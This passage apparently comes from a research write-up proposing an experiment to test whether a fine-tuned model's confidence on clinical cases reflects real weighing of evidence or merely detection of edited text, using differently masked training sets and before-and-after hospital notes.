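A researcher could fine-tune several copies of one model on the same patients, using success rates as targets. One copy would train on silent deletions, another on placeholders, a third on vaguer wording and a fourth on a mixture. All versions of a patient's case would stay in the same set, and some diseases would appear only in the test set. The researcher would then test every copy on every editing style. The 40 cases from Ajmal M. and colleagues would be useful for testing because clinicians removed some clues and made others vaguer.

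For the copy trained on silent deletions, the two explanations predict different results:

| Change to the test case | If the model weighs evidence | If it detects deletions |
|---|---|---|
| Delete an important troponin result | Confidence falls | Confidence falls |
| Make the same result vaguer | Confidence falls | Little change |
| Delete an old knee operation | Little change | Confidence falls |
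| Change the troponin values but keep the rise and fall | Little change | Little change |

The second and third rows can distinguish between the explanations, but the first, which is closest to the usual test, can't. The last row is a control like the one in ChainCheck, and a large fall there would suggest that the model responds to altered text in general.

The final test should use notes that nobody has edited. A hospital could save the note a doctor writes at 8 am, while the troponin result is pending, and the updated note from noon. Other findings may change in those four hours, so the researcher should measure the model's success rate on both sets of notes and compare how much success and confidence change. MIMIC-IV has no such notes, so they would have to come from elsewhere. If the confidence of the copy trained on deletions matched its success rate as closely on these notes as on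 masked cases, traces left by masking could not explain its performance.
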